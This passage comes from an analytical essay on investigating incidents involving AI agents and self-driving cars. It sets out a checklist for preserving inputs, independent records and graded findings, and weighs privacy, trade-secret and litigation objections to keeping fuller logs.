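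2. Keep the inputs as the observer received them. For a language model, that means the full request, with its shortened text and reduced images. For a car, it means the raw sensor returns, and for a remote operator, the video at the quality that reached their screen. Nobody can test what an observer could have noticed in an input that no longer exists. Pustozerova and colleagues add that a version number is enough for a source that doesn't change, but memory that an agent can rewrite has to be copied in full.
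3. Obtain a record that the party under review doesn't control. Zhao recommends naming a second record keeper for every type of important action and comparing the two records in both directions, which can reveal both missing and invented entries.
4. Publish a recorder's limits with its footage. People form an opinion when they first watch a video, often months before an expert examines it. A short note could read: "This camera makes dark areas look darker than they do to the eye. Nobody has yet compared the picture with the scene." The note should include only what someone has checked, so that it doesn't become an argument for one side.
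5. Test at the scene, or by rerunning the system, before giving a verdict. Officials find it hard to withdraw a confident statement, and the test may take only a few days. Legal deadlines need not get in the way, since Article 73 allows an incomplete first report. A company can report that a collision happened and say that it has not yet established whether the system could have detected the pedestrian in time.
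6. Disclose the assumptions behind every reconstruction, and show how the result changes under reasonable alternatives. If a driver could have stopped with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds but not with 2 seconds, then "avoidable" is a misleading summary.
7. Record a first judgment from someone who doesn't know the outcome. With an AI agent, a reviewer could read the contexts from five similar steps, only one of which led to harm, and write down what stands out in each. A person who gets just one context will guess that something went wrong and look for it.
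8. Grade confidence in each finding separately. There is often excellent evidence that something was present and poor evidence that anyone could have noticed it. A single grade for the whole review can make the weaker finding look as strong as the other.

Some of these items are already normal in other fields, while others are inferences from the cases and experiments:

| Item | Failure it would have caught | Basis |
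|---|---|---|
| Testable claim | "Entirely avoidable" in Tempe depended on a very quick driver or a margin of inches | Existing practice in auditing; an inference for claims about perception |
| Inputs as received | In *Benavides*, Tesla said for years that it didn't have the crash data | Published proposals for agents; an inference for other observers |
| Independent record | A hash chain flagged none of 28 false logs | Existing practice in auditing; a published proposal for agents |
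| Recorder's limits | Viewers took the dark Tempe video for the driver's view | Inference |
| Test before verdict | Tempe's police chief judged the crash from the videos alone | Testing is existing practice; waiting for the result is an inference |
| Disclosed assumptions | Nobody could trace the new pixels in the *Puloka* video | Existing practice for expert witnesses; an inference for companies' public statements |
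| First judgment | No single case, but experiments on hindsight show the bias | Existing practice in some fingerprint work; an inference for incident reviews |
| Graded confidence | Cruise staff assumed that officials had noticed the dragging in a video | Existing practice in intelligence and climate reports; an inference for incident reviews |

The invented database incident shows how grading might work. An agent deleted a table after its scaffold cut off a warning. The reviewer has the stored requests and the model provider's copies, and has rerun the step with the warning restored:

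| Finding | Verdict and confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The program's output contained the warning | Supported, high | The log has the full output |
| The warning didn't reach the model before the deletion | Supported, high | The stored requests are complete, match the provider's copies and don't contain it |
| The agent would probably have kept the table if it had received the warning | Supported, moderate | It deletes the table in 4 of 50 reruns with the warning and 46 of 50 without it |
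| The user could have read the warning on their screen | Undecidable | Nobody recorded what the screen displayed |

The third finding gets a lower grade because a rerun can differ from the original run in ways the reviewer hasn't noticed. The last row also lists the missing record, so the developer knows what to save next time.

Nobody has tested whether reviewers who follow such a list reach better verdicts. A fair test would stage incidents in which the researchers know what each observer could detect, then compare reviewers with and without the list. Until then, the reasons to use the list are the failures it addresses and the evidence for some of its parts. The full list is too much for a minor incident. If an agent misfiles a document and nobody is harmed, a reviewer may need only a clear claim and the stored request.

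### Objections to fuller records

The requests sent to an office agent can contain private e-mails, medical details and passwords. Storing all of them creates a target for thieves, and EU privacy law requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. Ezell and colleagues propose redacted logs for incident reports and complete ones for investigators. They also suggest that companies keep logs for a short period by default and extend it when an incident needs further investigation. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies.

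Deleting records after 30 days protects privacy, but investigators can then use them only if someone notices the problem within that time. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend keeping records longer where incidents are more likely or could be worse, such as when an agent gives financial advice, can make purchases from a user's accounts or views material about weapons. Some business customers have agreements under which the AI company stores nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in those cases and suggest restricting who qualifies for such agreements.

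Redaction can also remove the text a reviewer is asking about. A company can limit the damage by marking the place, length and type of each cut, and by keeping a checksum of the original so an investigator can later confirm that the original hasn't changed. A plain checksum of something short, such as a phone number, is unsafe to publish because anyone can try every possible number until one matches. Adding a secret random value before computing the checksum prevents this.

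Publishing only statistics doesn't fully protect confidential information either. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could file false reports to extract it from the totals. Suppose a regulator publishes a category of incident once it has received five reports. A company that files four false reports and then sees the category appear learns that someone else had such an incident. To prevent this, the regulator would have to verify reports before counting them.

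Storage is a smaller problem for text than for vehicle sensor data, because a log of an agent's context can save repeated text just once. If a car's sensors produce one gigabyte per second, saving everything takes 3.6 terabytes an hour, while saving only the minute around an incident takes 60 gigabytes per incident. But a car that saves data only when its software detects trouble will lose the data from incidents the software missed, which are often the ones a reviewer most needs. A company could keep all the data for a few days and let a complaint or a police request, as well as the software, trigger permanent storage. It could keep a smaller record, such as low-resolution video, for longer.

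Companies also worry about trade secrets, since a full log can reveal a product's hidden instructions and scaffold design. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest different levels of detail for the public, for people trying to reproduce an incident, and for courts. Investigators can also examine a model on the company's premises or through a restricted connection, without the company handing over a copy. Ezell and colleagues point to the British and American government institutes that tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Those tests show that a company can give outsiders controlled access, although OpenAI was cooperating before a launch rather than defending itself after an accident.

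Pustozerova and colleagues raise the possibility that an attacker could cause an incident to force a competitor to reveal secrets in its report. They use this example to show why a company should separate the evidence it stores from what it discloses. The company can keep everything an investigator might need while publishing very little of it.

The hardest objection to answer is that plaintiffs and prosecutors can use complete records against the company that kept them. A company that expects to lose a lawsuit because of its logs has a reason to keep fewer of them. Pustozerova and colleagues offer aviation as a model. EU rules require people in aviation to report certain occurrences, and require names to be removed from the reports. The rules also protect people who report honest mistakes from punishment, but not in cases of gross negligence or deliberate violations.

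Aviation's rules would need to be adapted somewhat. They mostly protect individuals, such as a pilot or mechanic who admits a mistake, but the company usually has the most to lose from an AI log. A sensible version would protect the engineer who reports a fault and keep the company's written analysis out of court, as US law does with NTSB reports, but leave the underlying logs available to injured people. If the logs were protected too, a company could keep its most damaging evidence out of court by putting it in a report.

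That still leaves companies with some reason to record less, so lawmakers can't rely on them to keep records voluntarily. Lawmakers could require companies to keep inputs for high-risk uses, and let courts assume that a required record a company failed to keep would have hurt its case. Courts would have to apply this rule with care, because logs can also be lost by accident.
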